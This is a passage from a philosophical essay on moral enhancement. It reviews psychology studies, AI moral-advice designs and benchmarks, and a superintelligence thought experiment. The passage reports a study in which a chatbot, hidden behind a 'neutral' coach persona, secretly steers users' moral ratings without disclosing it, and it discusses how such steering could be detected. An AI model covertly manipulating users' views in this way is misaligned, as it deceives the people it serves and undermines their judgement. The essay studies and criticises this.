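Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983), in *The Relationship between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation*, argued that the test measures political attitudes. They asked students to answer it once as themselves and once as a radical or a conservative would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they pretended to be radicals. This would be odd if the score measured an ability, since people can't solve harder equations by pretending to be mathematicians. Emler and his colleagues concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by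 and large one and the same thing". Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, used a similar method with seventy-five politically active students and graduates in a different political culture, and took the results to support that interpretation.

Rest and his colleagues accept that the scores are related to politics. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, mention a review that found thirty-seven statistically significant links between the test and liberal attitudes, usually correlations of 0.40 to 0.60. Correlations of that size are large for psychology, but they mean that the two measures share only 16 to 36 per cent of their variation. Rest and his colleagues argue that people who develop postconventional reasoning stop supporting authorities unquestioningly and begin to hold them to account, so liberal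 positions usually suit them better, although they could use the same reasoning to criticise the left.

Narvaez and colleagues studied two churches in the same part of Minneapolis and St Paul, one liberal and one conservative, to show that moral judgement and ideology are distinct. They used members' Defining Issues Test scores, religious beliefs and political identity to predict their opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and gay rights. Together, the three measures accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation in these opinions (a multiple correlation of 0.79). They then got a similar result with a secular sample. They argue that if the test score were only another measure of ideology, adding it would not have improved the prediction as much as it did.

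The argument has limits. Two measures of the same thing can predict better together than either does alone, because each contains errors that the other partly corrects. The church sample was also small. The researchers kept only 96 of the 167 people who returned the questionnaires, excluding anyone with missing or inconsistent answers, and most of those excluded were over sixty.

Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, examined whether people from different political or religious groups who reason equally well answer the questions on a short version of the test differently, and found no significant bias of this kind. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, which used the same short test, cites this as evidence that its questions are free of bias. Han's result is a reason to trust comparisons between groups, but it doesn't fully answer Emler's complaint,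 which was about what all the questions measure together. If every question favoured people who are suspicious of authority, Republicans and Democrats with the same level of suspicion could still answer each one in the same way.

The test most plausibly measures a mix of ability and attitude to authority. A student is unlikely to score well without understanding abstract principles, but a student who understands them and prefers established norms will score lower. In the earlier hypothetical village, where young people defer to the elders, an enhancer who used the test as a process measure at the school would count continued deference as a failure to develop and favour teaching methods that reduced it.

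### Evidence on reasoning

Thinking more about something can strengthen people's existing feelings about it without changing their minds. In a 1973 experiment, Sadler and Tesser had participants meet a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then let some think about the partner and distracted the others. The participants who had time to think ended up with more extreme versions of their initial feelings.

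Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, found something similar for skill with numbers. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it meant. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. So 75 per cent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, though the cream can seem to work at first sight because 223 is the largest number. Numerate participants were more likely to see that the cream's users had done worse. In other versions, the same numbers described cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and whether crime had risen or fallen there.

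People did better on the gun question when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points for less numerate partisans and about 45 for highly numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, checking the figures carefully when the obvious answer was unwelcome and accepting it when it suited them.

If this were true, teaching people to reason about evidence could make them more partisan. But *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Emil Persson and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce the finding that bias grows with numeracy, and *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) found no such link either. People may still interpret figures in a way that suits their politics, but there is little reason to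 think that numerate people do it more. None of these researchers taught anyone to be more numerate, so even the original result would have been weak evidence about training.

Two controlled studies of ethics teaching come closer to the interventions Schaefer has in mind. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read and discussed an article about the ethics of eating meat, and the other read and discussed an article about charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second. In campus food receipts for 495 of the students, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed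 at 52 per cent in the second.

In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the same researchers had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. The share who thought factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, but it did not change in a comparison group that hadn't taken the class. Half the students also watched a film with footage of factory farms, which made no detectable difference to their opinions.

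These are good studies because the researchers recorded what students bought. They show that an hour or so of reading and discussion can shift both opinions and conduct. But they provide little evidence about improving the capacity to reason. Both groups in the first study practised the same kind of discussion, so the difference between them came from what they had read, and the article on meat argued for a particular conclusion. An equally skilful article defending farming might have moved opinion the other way. The students were free to reject the conclusion, and most did. Schaefer exempts ordinary argument from his objections because people are free to reject it, but a teacher who chose the article to reduce meat-eating would have a conclusion in mind.

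Ethics professors, who are trained in moral reasoning, differ from other professors more in their views on eating meat than in how often they report eating it. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the non-philosophers. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the non-philosophers. The behaviour was self-reported, and people who become ethicists may differ from others to begin with. Still, the gap between opinion and conduct suggests that moral reasoning must be combined with self-control or habit to improve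 conduct.

### Evidence on attention

Mindfulness meditation, in which people attend to their breathing or present experience without judging it, is the most widely used training in attention. It seems morally neutral, since a person can pay closer attention to anything.

Poulin, Ministero and colleagues (2021), in *Minding Your Own Business?*, suspected that the moral effects of mindfulness would depend on whether people see themselves mainly as separate individuals or mainly in terms of their relationships. In the first experiment, 366 participants did either a short mindfulness exercise or a comparison exercise, and then had the chance to help a charity by stuffing envelopes. Mindfulness made the more independent people help less and the more interdependent people help more. In the second experiment, the researchers prompted 325 participants to think of themselves in one way or the other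 before the exercise. Mindfulness again reduced volunteering among those prompted towards independence and increased it among those prompted towards interdependence.

This is among the clearest cases of amplification psychologists have found, and the second experiment is especially useful because the researchers created the difference in outlook. But the participants did only one short exercise, and the result needs independent replication before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about months of training.

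Mindfulness may also shift people in one direction by reducing guilt. *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 participants. After people had thought about someone they had wronged, a session of focused breathing made them feel less guilty and less inclined to make amends. Loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct good wishes towards others, weakened that inclination less. Feeling less guilty may be good for someone who blames herself for things that weren't her fault, but it doesn't make someone who has wronged a friend a better moral agent.

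Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The Limited Prosocial Effects of Meditation*, combined earlier trials and found moderate improvements in compassion and empathy, but none in aggression or prejudice. Compassion improved only in studies where the meditation teacher was one of the study's authors, or where the comparison group was on a waiting list. This pattern suggests that enthusiasm and expectations produced much of the benefit, which runs against the popular belief that meditation itself makes people kinder.

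The nine-month ReSource project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer in Germany, compared three kinds of mental training, each lasting three months. The first trained attention and awareness of the body, the second trained compassion and the acceptance of difficult emotions, and the third trained people to understand their own thoughts and other people's. In *Differential Benefits of Mental Training Types for Attention, Compassion, and Theory of Mind*, Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020) tested about 330 adults and found that attention improved after attention training, compassion rose most after compassion training, and only the third kind of training made people better at working out what others were thinking.

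In *Distinct Mental Trainings Differentially Affect Altruistically Motivated, Norm Motivated, and Self-Reported Prosocial Behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) measured participants' conduct with economic games and donations, among other things. Altruistic behaviour increased most after compassion training. This is evidence for the distinction that Schaefer and Savulescu draw between empathetic understanding and sympathy, because people learned to understand others better without a comparable rise in generosity. The training with the clearest moral benefit was also the one that comes closest to instilling a value. The volunteers had signed up for nine months of mental exercises, so they were probably more interested in becoming compassionate than most people.

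### Evidence on empathy

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson, Klein and colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would improve her quality of life. Participants could move her ahead of children who had been waiting longer or were in greater need. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. In a companion experiment, people who favoured someone out of empathy agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral.

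So empathy made participants more likely to help, but only the person whose feelings they had imagined. It also led some to act against their own considered judgement. Kudlek reviews a related worry, that terrorists can be altruistic and empathetic in devoting their lives to a cause. Anyone who tries to increase people's empathy therefore needs to know for whom they will feel it.

In *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism*, De Dreu and colleagues (2011) concluded that oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, mainly strengthens favour towards one's own group and, to a smaller extent, increases hostility to outsiders. Many people had hoped it would increase trust and kindness in general. The researchers gave Dutch men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo. In one experiment, the men considered dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several.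 Those who had taken oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with an Arab or German name, while the placebo group made no such distinction.

Many findings in oxytocin research have proved unreliable, so De Dreu's result is not a secure example of a substance that amplifies existing loyalties, though it would be a good one if it held up. Walum, Waldman and Young (2016) estimated that the average study of nasal oxytocin in healthy people had only a 16 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of the expected size. When studies are this weak, a large share of the published positive results are likely to be false or exaggerated. Declerck and colleagues (2020), in *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust*, tested the field's best-known claim on 677 participants and found no overall effect on trusting behaviour. De Dreu's claim is a different one,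 so this finding doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason not to base a moral enhancement programme on either claim.

Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020), in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*, studied people's ordinary level of concern for others. In a national survey, Americans who scored higher on empathic concern had a larger gap between how they felt about their own party and how they felt about the other. In an experiment, students read about a campus protest against a controversial speaker. Those with more empathic concern showed more partisan bias in judging the events, including whether the speech should go ahead.

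The researchers measured empathic concern with a questionnaire and did not try to increase it, so people who care more about others may simply take politics more seriously. But the result fits Batson's. Partisans probably feel most concern for people they think the other party is hurting, and that concern can turn into anger at that party. In *Belief in the Utility of Cross-Partisan Empathy Reduces Partisan Animosity and Facilitates Political Persuasion*, Santos, Voelkel and colleagues (2022) persuaded people that empathy with political opponents is useful, and those people then felt less hostile towards the other party. An intervention that directs empathy towards opponents may therefore have the opposite effect to one that lets people direct it as they usually do.

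Imagining an opponent's point of view can also make people less receptive to it. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) asked participants to come up with arguments for a position they rejected. Those who first put themselves in the place of someone who held that position became less open to changing their minds. The researchers think this happened because the arguments participants attributed to the opponent rested on values they didn't share. Practice in imagining people who oppose foreign aid could therefore leave Nora more convinced that aid is right, depending on how she imagines them.

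### Amplifying and shifting

Together, these studies support a rough classification of the capacities. The last column is a judgement of how reliable the findings are.

| Capacity | Probable effect on starting values | Direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Amplifies | Towards the person's own considered judgement | Moderate for conduct |
| Reasoning skill | Unclear | Possibly towards questioning authority | Weak, mostly correlations |
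| Attention | Probably amplifies; may also reduce guilt | Depends on how people see themselves | Weak to moderate |
| Understanding others' minds | Mostly leaves them in place | None that is consistent | Weak to moderate |
| Compassion | Shifts | Towards helping whoever people have in mind | Moderate |

Arguments about a particular issue are missing from the table because they are not capacities, but some of the best evidence for a shift comes from studies of such arguments, including the meat studies. The capacities on Schaefer and Savulescu's list that appear least partisan also seem to shift people's values the least. That is welcome to someone who wants to avoid imposing conclusions but disappointing to someone who wants to make bad people better, because self-control and attention seem to help people act on the values they already have.

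An enhancer who knows her students' starting values can often predict how improving a capacity that amplifies those values will change the students. Poulin and colleagues used a few questions about how independent people felt to predict who would help less after a breathing exercise. An enhancer who knew far more about each student could probably predict much more.

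## AI systems that give moral advice or ask moral questions

Someone trying to improve people's morals can learn each person's starting values by talking with them individually, and a chatbot can do this with millions of people at once. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of AI system for moral improvement, which differ mainly in how much of the thinking they leave to the user. *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber 2025) reviews these proposals and points out that all of them are speculative. Berber knew of no tool built for this purpose, although people can already discuss moral questions with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Experiments with these chatbots come closest to testing the proposed designs.

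### Four designs

The most directive system would decide for the user. Nora would describe her finances, the system would tell her to give forty pounds to a malaria charity, and she would do it. Unlike with the implant, she could follow the instruction without believing it. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that the builders would have to choose an ethical theory when philosophers haven't agreed on one, and that Nora's own judgement might weaken from lack of use. Even if she always did the right thing, she would be no better at working out what it was. Someone who cares mainly about people with malaria may not mind, because those people benefit either way. But a user who has stopped judging for herself is poorly equipped to notice when the system is wrong, which brings back the argument from Mill.

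Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) propose an adviser that applies the user's own values. Nora would tell it that suffering matters equally wherever it happens, and it would work out which charity best fits that principle. Its builders wouldn't have to choose a moral theory. The adviser could also correct for missing information and for lapses that Nora would regret.

Galatolo and colleagues reply that such an adviser risks becoming an echo chamber, because it only helps people follow principles they already accept. Given Huckleberry Finn's principles, it would tell him to report Jim. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the adviser must refuse some principles, such as causing as much suffering as possible. But whoever decides which principles to refuse takes a moral position, much like an enhancer who decides which factors count as bias.

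The charge is fair, but it covers only part of what the adviser would do. An adviser that kept showing Nora what her principles require could help her live up to them, and it might also lead her to change them. If she learned that her favourite principle requires something she finds appalling, she would have a reason to reconsider it, provided that she could see how the adviser reached its answer. Galatolo and colleagues complain that the adviser would give her only the answer, leaving her out of the reasoning.

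Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) propose a Socratic assistant that would question users to help them think through a decision, but leave the decision to them. It might ask Nora why only local appeals move her if distance doesn't matter, and then what follows from her answer. This is close to a private version of the logic course. According to Galatolo and colleagues, Lara and Deckers want the assistant to supply all the considerations a user needs, but don't specify what patterns of reasoning it should follow. An assistant could fairly ask "Have you thought about children who will die without a net?" or "Do you owe anything to the town that brought you up?", but asking only one of them would probably affect where the money went.

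In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues are more concerned with motivation. They argue that moral advice improves people's motives when it inspires them to act well, but not when it merely tells them what to do. They want designers to build inspiration machines and avoid authority machines. An inspiration machine suits Nora, who already knows what she thinks she should do. It is harder to say how directive such a machine is, because the user keeps her own judgement but the machine has to inspire her towards something. If Nora chooses the goal, the machine resembles the implant she asked for herself, which Schaefer allows. If the designer chooses it, the machine is a tool of direct enhancement, however gentle it is.

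Berber judges the proposals by their effectiveness, their effect on autonomy and their effect on the moral skills people would have without the AI. She concludes that no design does well on all three, and recommends developing a variety of tools for people with different weaknesses. She thinks that to be effective, even a system that aims only to improve capacities should eventually produce better decisions and behaviour. This conflicts with Schaefer's rule that an enhancer may not judge a programme by the conclusions people reach.

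### Whether questions leave the answer open

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that kept to asking questions while steering people in a direction it did not disclose. This format seems to protect users, since they have to supply the answers. The researchers recruited 53 young adults, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short descriptions of mildly wrong acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Forty-seven of them rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

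In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act. Its hidden instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but also told it to influence the rating. If a participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot was to lower the rating by bringing up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it was to increase it by bringing up factors such as irreversible harm or the duties of the person's role. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was to present these factors through questions and comparisons, end each turn with a question, and never reveal which way it was pushing. Participants didn't see the description of a neutral coach, only a chatbot called Coze, after the platform the researchers had built it on.

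In the other four rounds, a chatbot using the same language model talked about something unrelated to morality, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Average rating of immorality (1 to 9) | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
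| Chat on a non-moral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter row has fewer people because many participants never gave a rating below 5. The shift was large in the stricter direction, at about one and a quarter points, and about half a point in the lenient direction. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the further change was small enough to be due to chance. Participants' views on how much to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

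Participants found the steering chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the other one, and the researchers conclude that participants were unaware of being influenced. This is a weak test, since someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing her and still like it. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had seemed to favour one side would have been better.

Nobody in the study also discussed the acts with a chatbot that wasn't trying to steer them, so we can't tell how far five minutes of honest questioning would have moved the ratings. The steering chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where high and low ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues checked for this using ratings from the non-moral rounds that had started on the same side of 5. Immediately after the chat, the steered ratings had moved more than these,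 in both directions. Over the following two weeks, however, the unsteered ratings that had started above 5 fell as well, so some of the lasting leniency might have appeared without any steering. Choosing the direction at random for every rating would have avoided this problem.

The researchers also chose acts that people in an earlier test had rated as moderately wrong, so that judgements could shift either way. The results therefore don't show that a chatbot could change people's minds about torture or slavery. Even with these limits, the immediate shifts are good evidence that a polite questioner can move moral judgements in a direction its designer picked. The chatbot's manner was much like a Socratic assistant's, and many of its questions would have been reasonable in an ethics class. By Schaefer's test this was still direct enhancement, because the chatbot's instructions specified which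 way the user's view should go.

A user would have trouble discovering this from her own conversation, but someone who compared many conversations could do so fairly easily. Users who began with a strict view would have heard mostly excuses for the wrongdoer, and users who began with a lenient view would have heard mostly about the harm.

A system can also take part in a moral discussion without aiming for a particular conclusion. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 university students discussed whether a self-driving car should be programmed to sacrifice its passenger, hit ten pedestrians or leave the outcome to chance. Some groups had three students, while others had two students and a GPT-5 agent posing as a third. One version of the agent was friendly and sought consensus, while the other was sceptical and kept raising alternatives.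 Only about a quarter of the students in the groups with an agent realised that they had an AI teammate.

Jin and colleagues used a process measure, the share of each student's claims that came with a reason or a qualification. The share was 86 per cent in groups with the supportive agent, 77 per cent in groups with the contrarian agent and 76 per cent in all-human groups. The contrarian result is surprising if one expects challenge to sharpen reasoning, though those groups did connect their reasons to a wider range of moral concerns. In the supportive groups, the better-supported claims clustered around care and fairness. Groups with either agent also moved less between moral themes than all-human groups did, which could mean that the students were more focused or that they explored less.

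The researchers also recorded the students' choices about the car before and after the discussion. About a fifth of students changed their choice, with estimated rates of 30 per cent with the contrarian agent, 21 per cent with the supportive one and 17 per cent without AI. The differences were not statistically significant, but the margins of error were wide (15 to 51 per cent for the contrarian agent), so the study can't rule out a sizeable effect on students' choices. It gives firmer evidence that an AI participant can improve how people argue during a ten-minute discussion, though it doesn't show that the students argued any better the next day.

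### Reasons and ways of reasoning

An adviser that explains its verdicts seems to respect users more than one that only states them, because users can check the reasons. Galatolo and colleagues think that only exposure to sound moral reasoning can produce genuine improvement. But an explanation can also make a verdict more persuasive than it should be.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 participants answer eighteen moral dilemmas. One group answered alone. Others first heard the answers of six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. The rest first heard answers from what the researchers described as an AI system, which either gave bare answers or added one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played. In twelve of the eighteen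 dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what most people would say.

The researchers measured conformity on an index where a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.56 for people who heard bare AI answers, 1.23 for those who also heard reasons, and 1.12 for those who heard the actors. The difference between the last two was small enough to be chance. AI answers with reasons apparently influenced people about as much as a unanimous group of humans did, and bare AI answers influenced them less.

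The paper's description of the index is confusing. It defines the index as distance from answers derived from the group who answered alone, but the scripted answers were meant to contradict that group, so by this definition a low score would be a sign of independence. The paper is also unclear about which way the scripted answers leaned, since it describes them as following moral rules but concludes that the AI moved people towards weighing consequences. In interviews, people who had heard reasons tended to describe the AI as knowledgeable about ethics, while those who had heard bare verdicts called it soulless or undertrained. This fits the researchers' interpretation, but the finding needs a replication with clearer scoring.

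Another result, which doesn't depend on the index, comes from comparing the answers participants gave aloud with those they then wrote on a private form. The two differed in 56 per cent of cases in the group with the actors, but in only 2.6 per cent among people who heard the AI with reasons. People often went along with other humans in public but kept their own opinion, whereas with the AI they almost always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues suggest that the AI's reasons changed people's minds more deeply, which is possible, but they didn't question anyone again later.

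If the reasons did persuade people, this isn't necessarily bad, since people can weigh them like any other argument. But they may have responded to the sound of ethical reasoning rather than its content, since someone could just as easily have written the same kind of short justification for the opposite answer. To find out whether an adviser's explanations improve judgement, researchers would have to include some unsound ones, as with the books for Tolstoy's readers.

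A system can also give people a way of reasoning. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other reasoned as a utilitarian, who holds that the best act is the one with the best overall results. Participants discussed twenty dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then judged each case themselves.

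To measure the change, Lyu and colleagues used a method that estimates the two inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it, so both theories reject it. The method, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013, supposes that a person goes by outcomes with probability *U* and, when she doesn't, rejects the harm as such with probability *D*. She then rejects the harm in the dilemmas where the theories agree at the rate

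*a* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*,

and in those where they disagree at the rate

*b* = (1 − *U*)*D*.

So *U* = *a* − *b* and *D* = *b*/(1 − *U*). For example, a person who rejects nine of the ten harms that aren't worth it and five of the ten that are has *U* = 0.4 and *D* = 0.83. *D* is undefined for someone who always goes by outcomes, because 1 − *U* is then zero, and the researchers had to exclude a few such people.

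In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores by about one standard deviation of the starting scores and left their utilitarian scores roughly unchanged. The utilitarian chatbot did the reverse by a similar amount. Two weeks later, people had kept about 72 per cent of the deontological shift and 81 per cent of the utilitarian one.

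Both groups in the first experiment used a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of thinking about the same dilemmas repeatedly. But repetition alone would not explain why the two groups moved in different directions. It is less clear how general the change was, because the researchers tested participants on the same dilemmas they had discussed, and participants may have remembered some of their answers.

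The second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change carried over to new questions, and included a comparison group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards, everybody rated eleven proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, on subjects such as abortion, vaccination, gun ownership and the interrogation of terrorists. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. They found that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, reduced their willingness to vote for all eleven policies and their agreement with ten of them. Most of these reductions were between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy.

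The deontological chatbot's effect wasn't partisan, since it reduced support for both freedom of choice on abortion and torturing terrorists. Lyu and colleagues presented every policy as new, and they attribute the effect to people's reluctance to be responsible for a change that might violate a moral value. If they are right, the same chatbot might have helped to protect an existing right to abortion where people were voting on whether to end it. A plausible explanation for the utilitarian chatbot's lack of effect is that people who agree to judge policies by their results still disagree about what the results will be.

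The mediation analysis needs stronger assumptions than the rest of the experiment because Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not assign them a moral outlook. They also tested the policy views only once. Still, the two experiments give reason not to treat "reasoning well about dilemmas" as a single skill that a system could teach. A good moral reasoner both weighs consequences and respects rules. A system that regularly puts one of these first teaches a principle, which its users may then apply to questions the system never mentioned.

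### Standards for judging a system's influence

If conversations with AI systems will change people's views anyway, we need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. One option is to compare them with the changes that follow careful public discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this with deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts before giving their opinions again. A deliberative poll is therefore an idealisation procedure, a specified way of working out what people would value if they were better informed or better at reflecting.

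Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals on democratic reform, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and the behaviour of AI chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 US participants each talk to one of six language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed a group of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

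About 44 per cent of people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the older political questions and 1.30 on the questions about AI, though some of this will be because people answered slightly differently the second time. The average change on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as the change in the original poll. This link was statistically significant for both sets of questions and did not appear among those who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

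The conversations with models did not reduce polarisation as the polls did. In the polls, opinions moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. After the conversations, the spread of opinions widened by about 0.1 points, and the gap between the parties did not narrow. The widening was not significantly greater than among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.07), so the study doesn't establish that the models polarised anyone. It does suggest that talking to a model lacks something the polls provide, probably the company of people who disagree.

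Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, because people can accept deliberative polling as a fair process without agreeing on which policies are best. One advantage is that neither the researchers nor the companies that make the models chose the answers. But the benchmark scores a model by whether users' opinions move in the same direction as opinions in the polls. A model that gave people excellent arguments and moved them the other way would score badly, and so would one that helped them understand an issue without changing their minds. The benchmark therefore measures outcomes rather than process, using the poll results as an answer key. Those results depend on what the organisers counted as balanced, which experts they invited, and what Americans happened to think at the time.

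A poll of Huck's neighbours could have produced an answer key that favoured returning Jim, though good briefing materials might have prevented this. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change opinions in a very different way from deliberation even when the results match, and that some kinds of influence may be better than a poll's. They also advise developers against training models to score well. Such training would teach a model to move its users towards particular opinions. The benchmark is more defensible as a way of monitoring models, since a large departure from the polls would at least be a reason to investigate.

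Another approach is to test the system's own moral reasoning. Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark, AMAeval, to find out whether language models could serve as artificial moral assistants. In one case, a doctor's terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model first has to turn an abstract value, such as sanctity, into a rule for this situation, such as upholding the sanctity of life. It then has to decide whether an action, such as assisting the patient, satisfies or breaks the rule. The benchmark tests whether models can judge other people's reasoning at each step and produce good reasoning themselves.

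The score averages performance on these tasks and subtracts a penalty for ratings that differ greatly from human graders' ratings. The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 62.19, and the worst scored about 25. All the models did worse at deriving rules from values than at applying them. Galatolo and colleagues trained another model on the human ratings to grade the models' written reasoning. It agreed with the human graders only about 75 per cent of the time, so small differences in score mean little.

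The test also involves moral judgment. A grader who thinks respect for life is compatible with helping a dying patient may find the derivation in the doctor's case unconvincing, while another grader finds it obvious. Galatolo and colleagues want assistants to work with whatever values "the relevant moral authorities" provide, so those authorities choose the values instead of the designer. In the village where young people defer to the elders, the assistant would presumably learn its values from the elders.

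AMAeval's published results cover only openly available models from 2025 and earlier, and leave out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. There seem to be no published scores for newer models, so AMAeval's ranking is a poor guide to the systems people now consult. *MoReBench* (2025), which also tests the process of moral reasoning, included leading reasoning models. Their final answers scored highest on avoiding harmful outcomes (85.1 per cent on average) and lowest on the logical process of moral reasoning (64.9 per cent). Scores on MoReBench were only weakly related to users' preferences and to ability in mathematics and coding, so a generally more capable model will not necessarily reason better about morality.

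Both tests grade what a model writes but don't measure its effect on the reader. A model given Teng and colleagues' hidden instructions could do well on them, because each of its questions might be sensible and each of its inferences valid. To detect the steering, a tester would have to look at which considerations the model raised with which users.

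## Whether a superintelligence that foresees people's conclusions can leave them open

The steering chatbot had to slant its questions, and a tester could catch it by comparing conversations. An enhancer that could forecast the results of honest teaching would not need to slant anything. It could steer people by choosing which good reasoning course to offer them, even if every course had fair exercises and true facts.

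Schaefer complains that direct enhancers have "rigged the game", because people may go through the motions of reasoning but the enhancer has already arranged the outcome. He extends the complaint to enhancers who pick methods of reasoning to make people altruistic, because they justify the methods by the conclusions they produce and not by their reliability.

Humans who try to improve other people's moral reasoning can avoid that mistake fairly easily, because they usually can't tell where better reasoning will lead. Schaefer relies on this when he says that people may end up with values their enhancer strongly disagrees with. He thinks this possibility helps keep their views their own. A superintelligence would know in advance whether the people it improved would disagree with it.

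Suppose a superintelligence has to choose a reasoning course for a city of a million adults. (The numbers here are invented.) Courses A, B and C each raise the average score on a process measure from 55 to 75 out of 100. The superintelligence forecasts that after course A, 70 per cent of adults will agree with the contested claim that we owe strangers abroad as much as we owe our neighbours, compared with 50 per cent after B and 30 per cent after C. The process scores give it no reason to prefer any of the courses, but 400,000 more people will accept the claim if it chooses A rather than C.

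The superintelligence could also do nothing, in which case it forecasts that 40 per cent will agree. Schaefer's ranking of the origins of belief gives this option some support, since he would rather people got their views from nature than from another person's will. But many of that 40 per cent would get their view from the wills of other people, including parents, preachers and advertisers, and the city's reasoning would stay at 55. Doing nothing would also not be neutral if the superintelligence chose it because it preferred 40 per cent agreement to 50, since it would then be steering people just as it would by choosing a course because of the agreement it forecast.

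### The dispute over middle knowledge

One might reply that a superintelligence which chooses course A controls nobody, because everyone on the course thinks for herself and is free to disagree. Theologians and philosophers have argued about a similar reply since the sixteenth century, when the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to explain how God could direct everything that happens while people still act freely. Molina's followers define a free act as one that nothing beforehand determines.

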